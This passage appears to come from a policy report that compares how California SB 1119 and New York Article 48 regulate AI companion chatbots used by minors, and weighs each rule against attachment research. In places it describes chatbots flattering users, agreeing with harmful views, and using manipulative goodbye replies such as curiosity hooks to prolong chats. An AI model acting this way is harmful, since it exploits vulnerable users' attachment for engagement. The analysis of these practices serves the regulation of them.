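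| Choice | California SB 1119 | New York Article 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | No claims of emotion, romantic interest or a special understanding of the child | No suggestion of human emotions or a personal relationship |
| Memory | Off by default | No use of personal matters from earlier sessions or from more than 12 hours ago |
| Messages the AI sends first | Push notifications off by default | No unprompted questions about emotions |
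| Limits and breaks | One hour a session and two hours a day by default, plus usage reminders | Not covered |
| Goodbyes | No discouraging breaks or urging frequent returns | No emotional appeals |
| Agreement | No excessive praise or flattery | No flattery or sycophancy |
| Other people | No discouraging a child from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult | No encouraging secrecy or isolation |
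| Notice of changes | Risk assessment before a major change, but no notice to users | Not covered |
| Therapy exercises | No attempt to treat mental health unless regulated as a medical device | Not named, but the rule on emotional questions may restrict them |

The laws only partly match the evidence. California's final text covers a chatbot that tells a teenager she is wonderful, but it doesn't clearly cover one that agrees her boyfriend is neglecting her, which may do more damage. An earlier draft came closer to covering this, because it defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires mainly to increase engagement. When a user says goodbye, the rules against emotional appeals cover the needy replies that people already dislike. But in the experiment, people stayed longest when the chatbot hinted that it had something more to tell them. New York's wording may not cover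 that reply, because arousing curiosity isn't an emotional appeal.

New York's rule on memory would prevent companions from giving some of the most promising help. For example, a companion that had comforted a 17-year-old on forty nights would not be allowed to remind her that she calmed down each time. California's default has the same effect until a parent changes it, though users aged 16 and over can reopen stored conversations if the company doesn't use them to build lasting profiles. Lawmakers have reasons to be wary of companies that store teenagers' confessions, but attachment theory supports allowing some of this memory.

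Both laws still allow a companion to reply at any hour. California's daily cap applies to all of a company's companions combined, but a teenager who reaches it could open another company's app.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that under New York's law "it's unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." Because the state can impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, a cautious company might make its chatbot cold with minors. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, however, a cold reply to a goodbye made some adults feel worse. The Business Council, a New York business lobby, opposed the bill in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, partly because it would cover educational and general-purpose tools.

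These rules may affect adults too. In New York, a company may offer the restricted features only to users it has verified are adults. In California, it can either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections for children. Dana might therefore have to prove her age to keep a companion that remembers her. Californian minors may also face a gap in protection, because SB 1119 deletes the older rules for them, including the three-hour reminder. If that deletion takes effect on January 1, as most new California laws do, the replacement rules would not start for another six months.

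By July 2026, 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse. Oregon's and Washington's take effect on January 1, 2027. Spencer Fane's *Hey Human, Don't Forget I'm Not a Human* (2026) highlights Oregon's requirement that chatbots interrupt conversations and Washington's list of banned manipulative behaviors, which is more detailed than Oregon's or California's SB 243. Some states require reminders every three hours and others every hour for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Courts may add further rules. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October for allegedly harming children and deceiving adults.

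### The choices side by side

The expected effects below are on attachment to people, except where the table mentions comfort or use of the app.

| Choice | Anxious users | Avoidant users | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or cooler warmth | Weaker bond with the AI, but a cold reply may feel like rejection | More comfortable, but easier to keep the AI at a distance | Moderate for the bond (month-long randomized trial); theory for attachment style |
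| Memory | Can show that past fears were unfounded, but makes the AI harder to replace | May feel intrusive | Moderate that one month of memory does little on average; theory for the rest |
| Messages the AI sends first | Likely to feed checking if they ask for company | Practical reminders suit them; emotional questions may drive them away | Weak (Kai used such messages but did not test them separately) |
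| Limits and break reminders | Practice at coping alone if predictable; rejection if sudden | Comfortable, with little change | Weak (experiments on giving up AI altogether) |
| Plain goodbyes | Less guilt about leaving | Less reason to quit the app | Strong that manipulative replies prolong chats; theory for attachment style |
| Honest disagreement | Fewer needless conflicts, if the AI acknowledges the feeling first | Less support for the belief that asking for help is a burden | Moderate for willingness to repair conflicts; theory for attachment style |
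| Prompts toward other people | Helpful when calm, but may add to pleading during a panic | Possibly the most useful feature, if low-key | Weak (tested only as part of larger programs) |
| Notice before a personality change | Some dread beforehand, less shock afterwards | Little effect | Weak (reactions to sudden updates) |
| Attachment-based exercises | Practice at calming down before getting reassurance | Better if they lead to a request to a real person | Weak (Kai taught related skills, with no published retest of attachment) |
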